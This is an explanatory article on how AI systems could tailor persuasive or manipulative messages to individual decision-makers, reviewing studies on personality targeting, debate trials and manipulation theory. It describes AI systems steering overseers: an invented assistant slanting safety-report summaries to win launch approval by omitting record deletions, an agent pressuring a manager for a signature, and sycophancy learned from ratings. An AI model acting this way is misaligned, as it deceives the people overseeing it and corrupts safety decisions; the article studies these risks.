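# How AI systems could tailor their messages to influence particular decision-makers

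## What it means to tailor influence to a decision-maker

Tailored influence means fitting a message to what the sender knows about the recipient, to make it more likely to change what that person believes or does. Psychologists call this personalised persuasion, and people practised it long before computers. A car dealer does it, for example, by bringing up crash ratings after spotting a child seat in a customer's old car. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do the same in writing, for one person or a million, using whatever information someone gives them.

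A decision-maker is a person whose approval or refusal settles a matter, such as an executive, a government official, a board member or the maintainer of widely used software. Some of their decisions are about AI itself, including whether a system is safe enough to train, release or keep running. AI systems also increasingly draft the briefings that decision-makers read beforehand.

### Persuasion and manipulation

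In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) use "persuasion" as an umbrella term for influence on a person's beliefs or actions that the person could, at least in theory, resist. This excludes coercion, such as a threat of violence. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception, which creates a false belief, is one kind of manipulation, but people can also manipulate without saying anything untrue, for example by playing on a colleague's guilt until she signs a document.

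*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm occurs whenever someone tries to get round another person's reasoning, whether or not the attempt works. Outcome harm depends on whether the person changes their mind and whether the change is bad for them. The difference matters for safety decisions. If a slanted briefing steers an executive into a release that happens to go well, she has suffered no bad outcome, but she did not really make the decision, and the next slanted briefing may concern a worse system.

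Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main accounts into three rough families. The first holds that manipulation bypasses reason, often by staying hidden, but most people also call guilt trips and nagging manipulative, and those are hard to miss. The second holds that manipulation is trickery, which leads someone into a false belief, an unfitting emotion or a misplaced focus of attention. This describes Iago well but is a poor fit for a teenager who nags their parents, since the parents know exactly what is going on. The third treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, which covers the teenager but not a con artist who relies on deception alone.

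In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed that manipulation works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. A similar working definition, influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting a weakness or bypassing their judgement, covers most cases that matter for decision-makers. Some cases will still be hard to classify. Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book that the encyclopedia discusses, denies that any sharp boundary exists, and El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client about his body in the same session.

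### Where adapting to a reader turns into manipulation

Tailoring is compatible with either kind of persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues rank six mechanisms of AI persuasion by their risk of harm to a person's reasoning, and they rank personalisation lowest, below flattery and rapport and far below deception. Someone with a history of burnout has a particular reason to take a break, and a good adviser mentions it. An adviser recommending a train may tell one person that it is faster than the car and another that it produces lower emissions, depending on which they care about. Refusing to adapt can even be dishonest. A person who argues in jargon that the listener cannot follow has not offered reasons, and El-Sayed and colleagues class that as manipulation in the guise of rational argument.

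But the same knowledge also makes bad methods work better. For example, fearmongering may work more easily on a person prone to anxiety.

If a finance director always asks about cost first, an assistant that puts the cost at the top of its memo has adapted to her honestly. Suppose the assistant's notes also record that she signs quickly when she fears looking slow, and the memo opens with the news that two competitors have already signed. The news may be true, and even relevant if the competitors know something she doesn't. But if the assistant leads with it because of her fear, it would be just as effective at getting her to sign a bad contract as a good one.

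That last point makes a fairly usable test, and it has a precedent in philosophy. Moti Gorin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Cost is relevant to whether this decision-maker should sign, but her fear of looking slow only affects whether she will.

### Four steps, and what each one needs

Tailoring has always faced two practical obstacles: finding out what a person is like and then writing something that suits them. In *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* (2026), Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz call this the "identification-customization" challenge and argue that generative AI addresses it. Adding delivery and response gives four steps: learning about the person, choosing an approach, delivering it, and adjusting it based on the response.

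Tailoring draws on a profile, the set of facts about a person that someone has stored or a model has inferred. These facts can come from surveys and from the traces people leave online. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), an account of Teeny and Matz's work, adds chat histories, because people often confide in chatbots, and a chatbot could also learn more by asking questions. Age and sex may be too broad to be of much use, while clicks, posts and stated values reveal more. In an essay for TIME, professors who study persuasion distinguish light adaptation from what they call "deep tailoring", which targets a person's core beliefs, identities and needs.

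Much of the research describes people by the Big Five, the standard set of personality traits in psychology. Openness covers curiosity and a taste for new ideas. Conscientiousness covers self-control, diligence and attention to detail. Extraversion covers boldness and sociability, agreeableness covers kindness and a willingness to cooperate, and neuroticism covers irritability and proneness to anxiety. Each trait is a continuous scale, so people are scored on all five rather than sorted into types. Psychologists found the traits largely through language. People who call someone hard-working also tend to call that person prepared, and a statistical method called factor analysis groups such words together until about five clusters account for most of the variation. The scores predict some things, such as job performance from conscientiousness, though the situation also shapes how anyone behaves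 on a given day. A persuader could use the scores to choose an approach. A highly conscientious reader might respond to a complete checklist, and a highly neurotic one to reassurance or a threat. A separate body of research studies how accurately models can infer these traits from someone's writing.

The second step, choosing an approach, takes some knowledge of which appeal suits which person, plus the skill to write it. Models learn both from their training text. The TIME essay gives the example of moral values, where people on the political left tend to respond more to an argument that a policy is fair, and people on the right more to one about loyalty to their community. It also describes an experiment in which a GPT model wrote an advertisement from a one-sentence profile of someone "down-to-earth and traditional". Its line about not breaking the bank and getting the job done was more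 persuasive to people of that sort. El-Sayed and colleagues also count the arrangement of the choice itself as an approach, such as which figure comes first and anchors the reader's judgement, or which option applies if the reader does nothing. An assistant uses this kind of approach when it drafts a reply for a busy official and fills in "approved".

An AI system needs access to a decision-maker to tailor how it delivers a message. A chatbot can only answer when someone opens it, but an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as email, code or a browser, could write first and choose when. El-Sayed and colleagues list timing among the factors that affect how open a person is to persuasion, and an agent that can see someone's calendar could tell when they have ten minutes between meetings. A tailored message can also backfire, because readers who notice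 how much information about them it uses may find it creepy and resist.

To adjust its messages to a person, a system needs feedback and memory. Within one conversation, the feedback is the person's last reply. MIT Sloan describes a study of 72 employees of the consulting firm BCG in which staff checked a model's suggestions as they worked. Checking led the model to defend its suggestions more forcefully, even when they were wrong. This requires only the text of the conversation so far, not a profile of the person. To adjust over weeks, the system must also store what it learns and use it in later conversations. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that long contact lets influence proceed in small steps, some of them too small to notice.

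So a model with no memory and a one-sentence description of the decision-maker can carry out the first three steps in a single message. Only the fourth step requires continued contact, which an everyday work assistant has.

### Three sources of the influence

Three quite different things could produce a flattering paragraph well tailored to an executive, and it may be impossible to tell from the text alone which one did.

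In the simplest case, a person uses an AI system to sway a decision-maker. Gradient Institute's *Investigating Manipulative Applications of Generative AI* describes scenarios in which bad actors use a chatbot posing as a helpful assistant to collect personal details, or tailor endorsements while hiding their motives. In another, someone misleads government representatives about how their voters feel, and so influences policy without arguing for it. These scenarios are hypothetical, and the institute is building demonstrations of them.

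The influence can also come from a model that pursues an aim of its own. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say that a system has intent when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how a behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about consciousness. For example, an agent told to finish a software release might find that it needs one manager's signature and tailor its messages to her, although nobody told it to persuade anyone. One way to test for intent, which Carroll and colleagues take from earlier work on defining agents, is to change what the influence achieves and see whether the behaviour changes too. If the agent's notes to the manager are urgent only when it needs her signature, the urgency was probably a means of getting it. This test is hard to carry out because the system's picture of the world and its objective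 are usually inside the model, in a form no one can read directly.

The remaining source of tailoring is unplanned. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings. People compare replies, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. If people prefer replies that agree with them, the model learns to agree with them, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. This is a sort of tailoring, since each user gets an answer that suits them, but it serves no goal beyond good ratings. Burtell and Woodside (2023) make the general point in *Artificial Influence* that systems may persuade people without being designed to.

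Carroll and colleagues explain more exactly why training can do this. In their account, a system has an incentive to change a person if its output affects the person's state of mind, and that state of mind affects the reward that training maximises. An incentive is weaker than intent, because the system may never learn to exploit it, either through lack of data or because training settled on something else. The incentive is more worrying when training rewards months of use rather than only the next click, because the system then has much more to gain from changing someone slowly.

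Whether the pleasing model manipulates anybody depends on whether manipulation must be intentional, which is disputed. An influential account by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum requires the influence to be intentional as well as hidden, so a model without intentions cannot manipulate. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative output by its likely effect on the person's decision-making, so the pleasing model can qualify. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists possible sources for the missing intention: the designers, the product or service, the user, or simply the foreseeable effect, as in the law of negligence. The European Union's AI Act leans towards effects. Its draft wording, as El-Sayed and colleagues quote it, covered manipulative techniques with "the objective to or the effect of" distorting behaviour, although Article 5 of the Act applies only where significant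 harm results or is likely.

An organisation that wants to protect a decision is better off watching for the effect of tailored influence than for its source, because people can see the effect. The source still matters afterwards, when someone has to fix the problem, since banning a malicious user does nothing about a model that flatters everyone.

### Why a decision-maker is an unusual target

Most experiments on AI persuasion test members of the public, as voters or shoppers. Akbulut and colleagues, for instance, recruited their 10,101 participants through crowd-working platforms. Decision-makers differ from these people in several ways, most of which help whoever is tailoring the message.

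A persuasive effect too small to interest an advertiser can matter a lot when one person makes the decision. Suppose a message raises the chance of a yes from 40% to 44%. A campaign that sends it to 100,000 voters gains about 4,000 votes, which may or may not change the result. Sending it to the one official who decides has a one-in-25 chance of changing the outcome.

Decision-makers are also few, and they have extensive public records. A senator's record includes speeches, votes, interviews and the published opinions of former staff, whereas a shopper leaves mainly clicks. Anyone trying to sway a minister could already pay a person to study him, as lobbyists do. AI models make this cheap enough to be worth doing for deputies, advisers and committee clerks too.

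The other difference is the amount of contact. A political advertisement reaches a voter for a few seconds, but an executive who uses an AI assistant for email, summaries and drafts may read its wording dozens of times a day, often in the minutes before she makes a decision.

Decision-makers may also be more resistant to influence. El-Sayed and colleagues list subject knowledge among the factors that affect how easily a person is influenced, and senior people often know their subject well. They often also have staff who read the same papers and colleagues who will ask them to explain themselves. Effects measured in crowd workers therefore can't be assumed to apply to a cabinet minister. Akbulut and colleagues found that effects differed even between public policy, finance and health questions, and between countries.

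### One test report, two readers

An invented example shows how little it takes to tailor influence to a decision-maker. A company has tested version 2 of an agent that manages customer records. According to the full report, the agent failed in 3 of 1,000 runs, compared with 5 of 1,000 for version 1. In each of the three failures, it deleted records it had no permission to touch, and engineers restored them from a backup within an hour. All three happened among the 40 runs in which the database connection dropped partway through. The report also gives Thursday as the launch date.

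Two people must approve the launch: an executive who has promised the date to the board, and a safety reviewer whose colleagues know her as cautious. An assistant summarises the report for each of them, and for one of the reasons above (a user's instruction, an aim of its own, a habit of pleasing) its summaries lean towards a yes. The executive reads this:

> Version 2 passed 99.7% of its 1,000 test runs. Failures are down 40% on version 1. Launch is on Thursday.

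The reviewer gets something more sober:

> Three of 1,000 runs failed (0.3%; 95% confidence interval roughly 0.06% to 0.9%). In all three, the agent deleted records without permission. Engineers restored every record within an hour. Full logs of the three runs follow.

Every sentence in both is true. The executive's version uses framing, in which people respond differently to the same number depending on whether it is presented as a success or a failure. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation with a 90% survival rate than one with a 10% fatality rate, though the two rates are equivalent. The 40% is also correct, since 3 is 40% less than 5, but it means almost nothing because a gap this size often arises by chance. If eight failures were each assigned to one of two identical versions by coin toss, the split would be 5 to 3 or more uneven about 73% of the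 time.

The reviewer's version is the more interesting one because it seems candid. It leads with the bad news, gives a margin of error and attaches the evidence, which a careful reader takes as signs that she can relax. But it doesn't mention that the agent failed only in runs where a connection dropped. It failed in 3 of those 40 runs, or 7.5%, and in none of the other 960. If connections drop in one out of five live runs, rather than one out of 25 as in testing, the expected failure rate is 7.5% of a fifth, or 1.5%. That is five times the figure in the summary and outside its confidence interval, which was computed correctly but holds only if live use resembles the test. The logs don't make this clear either, because they show the three dropped connections but not how rare dropped connections were in the runs that passed.

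In a 1996 paper summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Noggle held that just as a belief falls short when it is false, attention falls short when too much of it goes to what matters less for the choice at hand. Both readers' attention falls short in this way, though neither believes anything false.

Every summary has to leave things out and start somewhere, but that does not excuse deliberately framing this one to influence its reader. The encyclopedia entry includes a similar argument about deliberate framing, using the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers there cannot help bumping into each other, but that does not excuse a man who uses the crowding to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes.

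Honest summaries of this report would still differ. The executive might get three sentences that include what a week's delay would cost, while the reviewer might get two pages with the interval and the logs. Both summaries would say near the top that the agent deleted customer records in 3 of the 40 runs where the connection dropped. The slanted summaries both leave this out, so if the two readers compared them, they would notice the difference in tone but could still miss the omission unless one of them opened the report.

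## Messages written to match a reader's personality

Researchers have tested personality matching mostly with advertisements aimed at the public. The results still give some idea of how much more effective a message is when its writer knows a trait of the reader, and how often knowing it makes no difference.

### The Facebook campaigns of 2017

The best-known test, *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), predates chatbots. Facebook did not let advertisers choose their audience by personality, but it did let them choose by Likes, the pages and posts a user had marked with approval, so the researchers used Likes to infer personality. They had a database of people who had shared their Likes and completed a 100-question personality test, which showed them which Likes went with which traits. For example, liking "Stargate"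 went with introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" went with extraversion. An advertisement aimed at people with one of those Likes would reach mostly introverts or mostly extraverts, although the team knew only a single Like about each person.

The researchers' largest campaign was for a British beauty retailer. They wrote some advertisements for extraverts and others for introverts, and showed both kinds to both audiences. Over a week the advertisements reached about 3.1 million women, who made 390 purchases. Women who saw an advertisement that matched their presumed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy. The absolute difference was small, at about 15 purchases per 100,000 women with a match and 10 without, or one extra sale for every 19,000 women. Matching made no difference to how many women clicked.

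The other two campaigns promoted games. Matching a crossword app's advertisement to people's openness raised installations by 31%, but the gain came entirely from people low in openness. Of these, 0.96% installed the app after seeing the matching version, compared with 0.41% after seeing the other. People high in openness installed it slightly more often after seeing the mismatched version (0.53% against 0.48%), but that difference could be due to chance. For a puzzle game with an introverted audience, the team replaced the company's usual loud message with "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?" and got 15% more installations. That campaign had only one audience, so its results alone can't show whether the new message worked because it matched introverts or because it was more appealing in general.

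Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, objected that these designs do not support conclusions about cause. A proper experiment assigns people to versions at random, but an advertising platform's software tends to send each advertisement to the people it predicts will respond. The introverts who saw the introverted advertisement may therefore have differed from those who saw the other one, perhaps in age or spending on cosmetics. The crossword campaign may have had this problem too. Among people low in openness, the matching version reached 18,210 and the other only 8,926, though unequal budgets could also explain the gap.

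The original team replied that this kind of optimisation was extremely unlikely to explain the same pattern across several campaigns. They have a point, since a bias would have to favour one advertisement among introverts and the opposite one among extraverts. But a system that learns which people respond to which advertisements might produce roughly that bias. The campaigns are therefore good evidence that a matched advertisement, delivered by Facebook, can sell more, but weaker evidence that the wording was the reason.

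### Advertisements written from one line of description

Later experiments avoided the platform problem by showing messages to participants in surveys. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies with 1,788 participants in total, in which OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, both long superseded, wrote the messages. The models received almost no information about the reader. A typical instruction was "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic", and its counterpart used "reserved and quiet" instead.

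In the opening study, 120 participants saw both versions, rated on an 11-point scale which one worked better for them, and then completed a Big Five questionnaire. Extraverts leaned towards the extraverted version. The standardised coefficient was 0.40, meaning that a participant one standard deviation higher in extraversion leaned 0.40 standard deviations further towards that version. The figures for openness and conscientiousness were 0.36 and 0.29. A repeat with 471 participants produced smaller effects, between 0.16 and 0.29. The researchers told some participants in the repeat that an AI had written the advertisements, and told others that it had also tailored them to personalities. Neither disclosure made a detectable difference. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports a similar result for political advertisements.

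Matching messages to a reader's agreeableness had no effect in any of the three studies that tested it. For messages promoting sneakers, matching worked for openness and extraversion but not for conscientiousness. Tailoring exercise messages to whether a person mainly pursues gains or avoids losses had an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Appeals for climate action worked better when they matched a reader's concern for loyalty, fairness or authority, but not for care or purity. Of the 33 effects the researchers counted, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

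Matching messages to personality affected participants' opinions more than the amounts they said they would pay or donate. When participants saw several phone advertisements, they said they would pay $33 more for the phone in the extraverted advertisement for each standard deviation increase in their own extraversion. In a stricter version, 320 participants each saw just one phone advertisement and one political speech. Their ratings still favoured matching messages (coefficients of 0.25 and 0.23), but the effects on what they would pay or donate fell to 0.04 and 0.08, neither statistically distinguishable from zero.

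The last study came closest to what a persuader would do. The researchers invited back people whose personalities they had measured six to nine months earlier, and had the model write a new advertisement for each of 297 people based on that person's most pronounced trait. People who first saw a tailored advertisement for a weekend in Rome rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than others rated a generic one, and said they would pay $117 more for the trip. For sneakers, the differences were small and not significant.

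However, no participant in that study saw an advertisement tailored to someone else's personality, so it is hard to know whether people liked the tailored version because it suited them or because the instruction to tailor it had made it livelier. The Rome advertisement for people low in conscientiousness told them to sleep in and forget about schedules, which may well appeal to organised people on holiday too.

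### The topic can matter more than the reader

Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, tested personality-matched messages with 618 participants in China. In their first study, GPT-4 wrote messages about flu vaccination and smartwatches for people high or low in openness and conscientiousness. Ten psychology students all agreed on which trait each message was meant to match, so GPT-4 had clearly followed the researchers' instructions. But matching had an effect in only one of the four combinations of trait and topic, where conscientious people preferred the conscientious message about the vaccine.

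Participants generally favoured the smartwatch advertisements written for people low in openness and low in conscientiousness, whatever their own scores. The reason seems to be that tailoring the style had also changed the content and weakened the argument. The low-openness advertisement covered health data, calls and payments, while the high-openness one called the watch "a timepiece of art" and gave little detail about what it did.

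The researchers then told the model which features every version had to mention, and matching effects appeared for several traits and topics. But participants generally preferred an extraverted pitch for a music festival and an agreeable one for a donation, regardless of their own personality. If this carries over to work documents, an assistant that knows nothing about a safety reviewer could still influence them by making its memo sound careful, because most people probably expect that of a safety memo.

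Writing skill doesn't seem to be the limit either. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared advertisements that a model had written for people high in openness or neuroticism with ones by human experts. Among 400 participants, the model's advertisements won 51.1% of preferences and the experts' won 48.9%. Both the model and the experts were tailoring, so the comparison cannot show whether tailoring itself helped. The experiment also dates from a 2024 short paper, and newer models may write better. In the team's newer experiment, with 800 participants and no targeting, the model's advertisements won 59.1% of preferences by using general appeals such as authority and popularity. The model therefore did better without targeting, though the two experiments differ in other ways, including the use of images.

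### Tailoring to the wrong person

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) included the comparison that the Rome study lacked. Participants read six short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities, some written by GPT-4.5 and some by people. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader, and some were tailored to the reader's opposite. The tailoring used age, sex, politics and religiosity rather than personality. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see a mismatched post meant for a young, secular, left-leaning woman. Each participant had a real bonus of ten cents to keep or divide among the charities.

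In the first experiment, with 658 participants, true tailoring raised no more money than a generic post, and false tailoring raised less. In the second experiment, with 642 participants, readers gave an average of 13.7% of their bonus to each truly tailored post, 11.1% to each generic one and 11.0% to each false one. True tailoring therefore raised about a quarter of a cent more per post than generic writing, while false tailoring made almost no difference. The model's posts were the same in both experiments, so the change came from new readers, new human-written posts or chance.

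Readers also rated the posts for persuasiveness. In both experiments, the model's false posts scored clearly lower than its generic ones, while the human writers' false posts did not. This may be because the model tailored more heavily, which made its mistakes easier to notice. If so, an AI system with a wrong profile of a decision-maker would be less persuasive than one with no profile.

### Inferring personality from text

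These survey experiments measured people's traits with questionnaires, but a persuader is unlikely to get a minister to fill one in and would have to infer the traits instead. Matz and colleagues' 2024 paper lists Likes, social media posts, profile pictures, card spending and phone sensors as sources that other researchers have used. It also cites a finding that algorithms predict openness and extraversion from Facebook updates more accurately than conscientiousness or agreeableness. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* repeats a well-known claim that an algorithm with 300 Likes can judge someone's personality better than their spouse can, and extends the idea from what people write or like to what they choose to read.

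Language models can score messages for personality traits. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* describes an experiment in which a language model scored ten real political advertisements from Facebook for openness. The researchers measured how well an advertisement matched a reader by the distance between their openness scores, |z(reader) − z(advertisement)|, where z is the number of standard deviations a score is above or below average. Across samples of 440 and 804 people, readers found an advertisement more persuasive when this distance was smaller.

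A newer method estimates personality from a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes to represent text. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to estimate a listener's Big Five traits from the activations of a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B. A probe multiplies the activations by a set of learned weights, adds a constant and converts the result into a probability, such as a 75% chance that the listener is high in agreeableness. Training one took only about 100 invented conversations for each label. Running one takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations.

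To compare the probes with people's questionnaire scores, which run from 1 to 5, the researchers converted each probability P into a score of 1 + 4P. A 75% chance of high agreeableness becomes a score of 4. This confuses the probability that someone has a trait with how strongly they have it, so a person whom the probe rates as almost certain to be slightly more agreeable than average will get nearly a 5.

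The examples also suggest that the probes pick up the mood of a conversation as much as the person's character. In a conversation where someone refused to donate to charity, the probe's estimate of their agreeableness stayed low, and its estimate of their neuroticism was highest around the refusal. In another, the estimate of agreeableness dropped sharply when the listener asked a clarifying question, though they later donated. Much of a safety reviewer's job is asking clarifying questions, so a probe like this could easily misclassify one as hostile.

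Another problem is that a personality profile based on a decision-maker's texts may describe the speechwriter or AI assistant that drafted them. Staff write many of a senator's speeches, and an AI assistant may have drafted an executive's emails.

### How accurate a profile of one person would need to be

Accuracy is usually measured as the correlation, r, between people's inferred personality scores and their questionnaire scores. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the inferred score has a ½ + arcsin(r)/π chance of putting someone on the correct side of average. That chance is two in three when r is 0.5, and it reaches nine in ten only when r is about 0.95.

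Even questionnaires don't manage that. When Matz and colleagues retested the participants who returned after six to nine months, the old and new scores correlated at 0.88 on average, which by the same formula puts a person on the same side of average about 84% of the time. An algorithm can't reasonably be expected to predict someone's questionnaire scores more accurately than their earlier scores on the same questionnaire do.

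Errors in inferring personality matter less when the inferred score is far from average. If someone's inferred score is 1.5 standard deviations above average, and inferred and actual scores correlate at r = 0.5, the person is actually above average about 81% of the time. An advertiser can therefore tailor messages only for people with extreme scores, but someone who needs one particular official's signature has to work with whatever personality that official has.

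Traits also predict responses only weakly, so even an accurate reading of a reader's personality gives a persuader limited help. The larger phone study found a coefficient of 0.29 for extraversion, which is treated here as a simple correlation. On that assumption, a reader known to be one standard deviation above average in extraversion will lean towards the extraverted advertisement more than the average participant does about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure falls to 56% if the persuader has only an inferred score at that level and inferred scores correlate with actual extraversion at 0.5.

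An advertiser with three million viewers can make money from guesses about personality that are right 56% of the time, but that accuracy is too low to rely on when targeting a single named person. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality*, a review of the field, notes that the 2017 Facebook study never claimed that every individual could be targeted successfully. A model in a live debate might use the other person's replies to correct a wrong guess, but it would get no replies to learn from while writing a single memo.

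Specific facts about a decision-maker are probably more useful for tailoring a message than personality traits. An assistant may learn more about how to write to a finance director from one old email thread than from her conscientiousness score. Matz and colleagues similarly suggest that more detailed information about the reader would probably make their messages more effective. The experiments on broad traits may therefore understate how persuasive an assistant with access to someone's inbox could be.

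### What a rating shows about a decision

Most of these results are participants' ratings of messages, and some record only which of two messages a participant preferred. A participant who prefers one of two phone advertisements may still not want a phone. The ratings show that a model can tailor a message to a personality trait and that some readers notice the difference. Collecting ratings is also a cheap way to choose between two drafts.

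Persuasiveness ratings are a less reliable guide to what people do. In the 2024 experiment where participants saw one message per topic, matching raised the ratings but had no detectable effect on what people would pay. In the second donation experiment, true tailoring raised more money than generic posts, although readers rated the two about equally persuasive. The correlations between a post's rating and the money it received were 0.34 and 0.38 in the two donation experiments, so a persuader who picked messages by their ratings would often miss the one that raised the most money.

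Decisions at work differ from persuasiveness ratings and small donations. The participants had no colleague to answer to and no opposing memo to read, and the donors had ten cents at stake. A safety reviewer could rate a blunt, badly written warning as unpersuasive and still refuse the launch because of it. Or she could find a polished summary too smooth and still approve the launch because it gave her no reason to stop. Ratings may also understate an effect, since each participant read a message only once. Matz and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure might strengthen the effect, but their studies did not test this.

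Researchers could test directly whether tailoring works by randomly sending people tailored or plain messages and recording what they decide. Suppose tailoring raised the chance of approval from 40% to 44%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 2,400 decisions after tailored messages and another 2,400 after plain ones. No official makes that many comparable decisions, so researchers could almost never tell from one official's record of approvals whether tailoring had swayed her.

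## Does knowing the person make a model more persuasive?

Persuasiveness ratings don't show whether anyone changed their mind, so several teams have measured opinions directly. They ask people what they think about an issue, have a model argue with them, and ask again, randomly choosing whether the model receives personal details about them. The best-known trial seemed to show that these details made the model much more persuasive, but its team later corrected the central comparison. A much larger set of trials has since put the gain at less than half a point on a 100-point scale.

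### A debate against GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans take part in 600 short written debates. Participants gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. A website then paired each of them with either another participant or GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, without telling them which. It gave each pair a proposition, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and assigned the sides at random. In half of the debates, the opponent, human or model, could see the participant's personal details, and the researchers told GPT-4 to use them to choose more convincing arguments.

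Each debate had a four-minute opening, then a three-minute rebuttal and a three-minute conclusion. The researchers had GPT-4 write only one or two sentences at each stage. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. For participants who had argued in favour, the researchers reversed the scores (A became 6 − A), so that a higher number always meant more agreement with the opponent.

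Compared with human opponents who knew nothing about the participant, GPT-4 with the six details raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). GPT-4 without the details raised them by 21.9%, and human opponents with the details lowered them by 15.7%, but both intervals included zero.

### What an 81% rise in the odds means

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance has odds of 1. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 1.812, which is a probability of 1.812 / 2.812, or about 64%. So if half of the people who debated a human finished above some point on the agreement scale, the result implies that about 64% of those who debated the personalised GPT-4 would finish above it. The gain in percentage points depends on the starting chance. A 20% chance rises to 31%, and a 5% chance to just under 9%.

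Salvi and colleagues report that personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties. This share matches their odds ratio of 1.812 exactly if the only thing recorded is whether a person ended up agreeing with their opponent. If one person debates the model and another debates a human, and their chances of ending up agreeing are p and q, then the chance that only the first agrees is p(1 − q) and the chance that only the second does is q(1 − p). The ratio of these two chances is the odds ratio, so the model wins 1.812 out of every 2.812 pairs that have a winner, or 64.4%. On an agreement scale with more steps, the same odds ratio gives a somewhat lower share, which falls towards 60% as the steps get finer.

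The confidence interval, converted in the same way, runs from 56% to 72%. If half of all pairs tied, the model would win about 32% of all pairs and the human about 18%.

In a simpler analysis, the personalised GPT-4's advantage over a human opponent was 0.36 of a point on the five-point scale. Some of that gap arose because debating in every other condition tended to push people further towards the side they had been told to argue, not because the personalised model had converted them.

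The researchers also split the propositions by how strongly people felt about them. The effect was clear for weakly and moderately held views. For the ten propositions with the strongest opinions, the estimate was 64.2%, with an interval from −14.7% to 216.1%. The interval is wide because only a third of the debates concerned these topics, and it includes both no effect and the full 81%. The trial therefore leaves open whether tailoring works on strong convictions.

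The fairest test of tailoring compares GPT-4 when it has personal details about the person it is trying to persuade to GPT-4 when it doesn't. The original paper reported a statistically significant difference (P = 0.04), but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) corrected a calculation error. In the corrected results, the personalised model's odds of persuasion were 48.7% higher than the plain model's, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6% (P = 0.07). The researchers now say that this comparison can't establish a benefit from personalisation.

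The well-known 64% result is still valid, but it compares a model that knew six facts about a person with a human who knew none. Part of the gap could come from GPT-4's general skill at arguing, and part from the handicaps of the human opponents, who sometimes had to defend a side they disliked and had only minutes to use any personal details they were given. When the researchers kept only opponents who believed in their assigned side, the model's advantage remained, though the sample was small.

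### Larger trials, smaller gains

Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and later also the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, led three of the studies on this question. In the earliest, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 wrote 200-word messages on four American political issues while each participant waited. Some participants read a message tailored to their own details, some read one tailored to details that were not theirs, and a third group read the model's best general message.

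Averaged over the issues, the correctly tailored messages moved opinions by 4.83 percentage points, the general ones by 6.20 and the wrongly tailored ones by 3.12. The difference between the correctly tailored and general messages could be chance, but the general messages clearly beat the wrongly tailored ones. These results only partly match the second of the two charity experiments by Caffier and colleagues, where correct tailoring had a slight edge, but a wrong profile didn't help in either study. Results varied a lot by issue. On sanctions against China, the general message clearly beat the correctly tailored one, moving people by 11.94 points against 7.29. On support for NATO, the correctly tailored message also did worse than the general one, but it did far better than the wrongly tailored one (5.62 against 0.96), so the model had fitted its text to real characteristics of these readers.

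GPT-4's messages were also no more persuasive when they drew on nine attributes than when they drew on one. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the strongest case for a policy may be the same for most people. They also suggest that GPT-4 may have poorly understood what particular groups believe, or that its picture of the average member may have come across as a stereotype.

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected in a letter that the model had barely personalised its messages. They also argued that demographic facts were too thin compared with the psychological traits that Matz and colleagues had used in their advertisements. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, accepted the first point and said they had never claimed that tailoring can't work. They rejected the second because party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes, and campaigns can obtain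 this information. Both sides have a case, since few campaigns know a voter's neuroticism score, but someone trying to sway one official isn't limited to the data that campaigns can buy about millions of voters.

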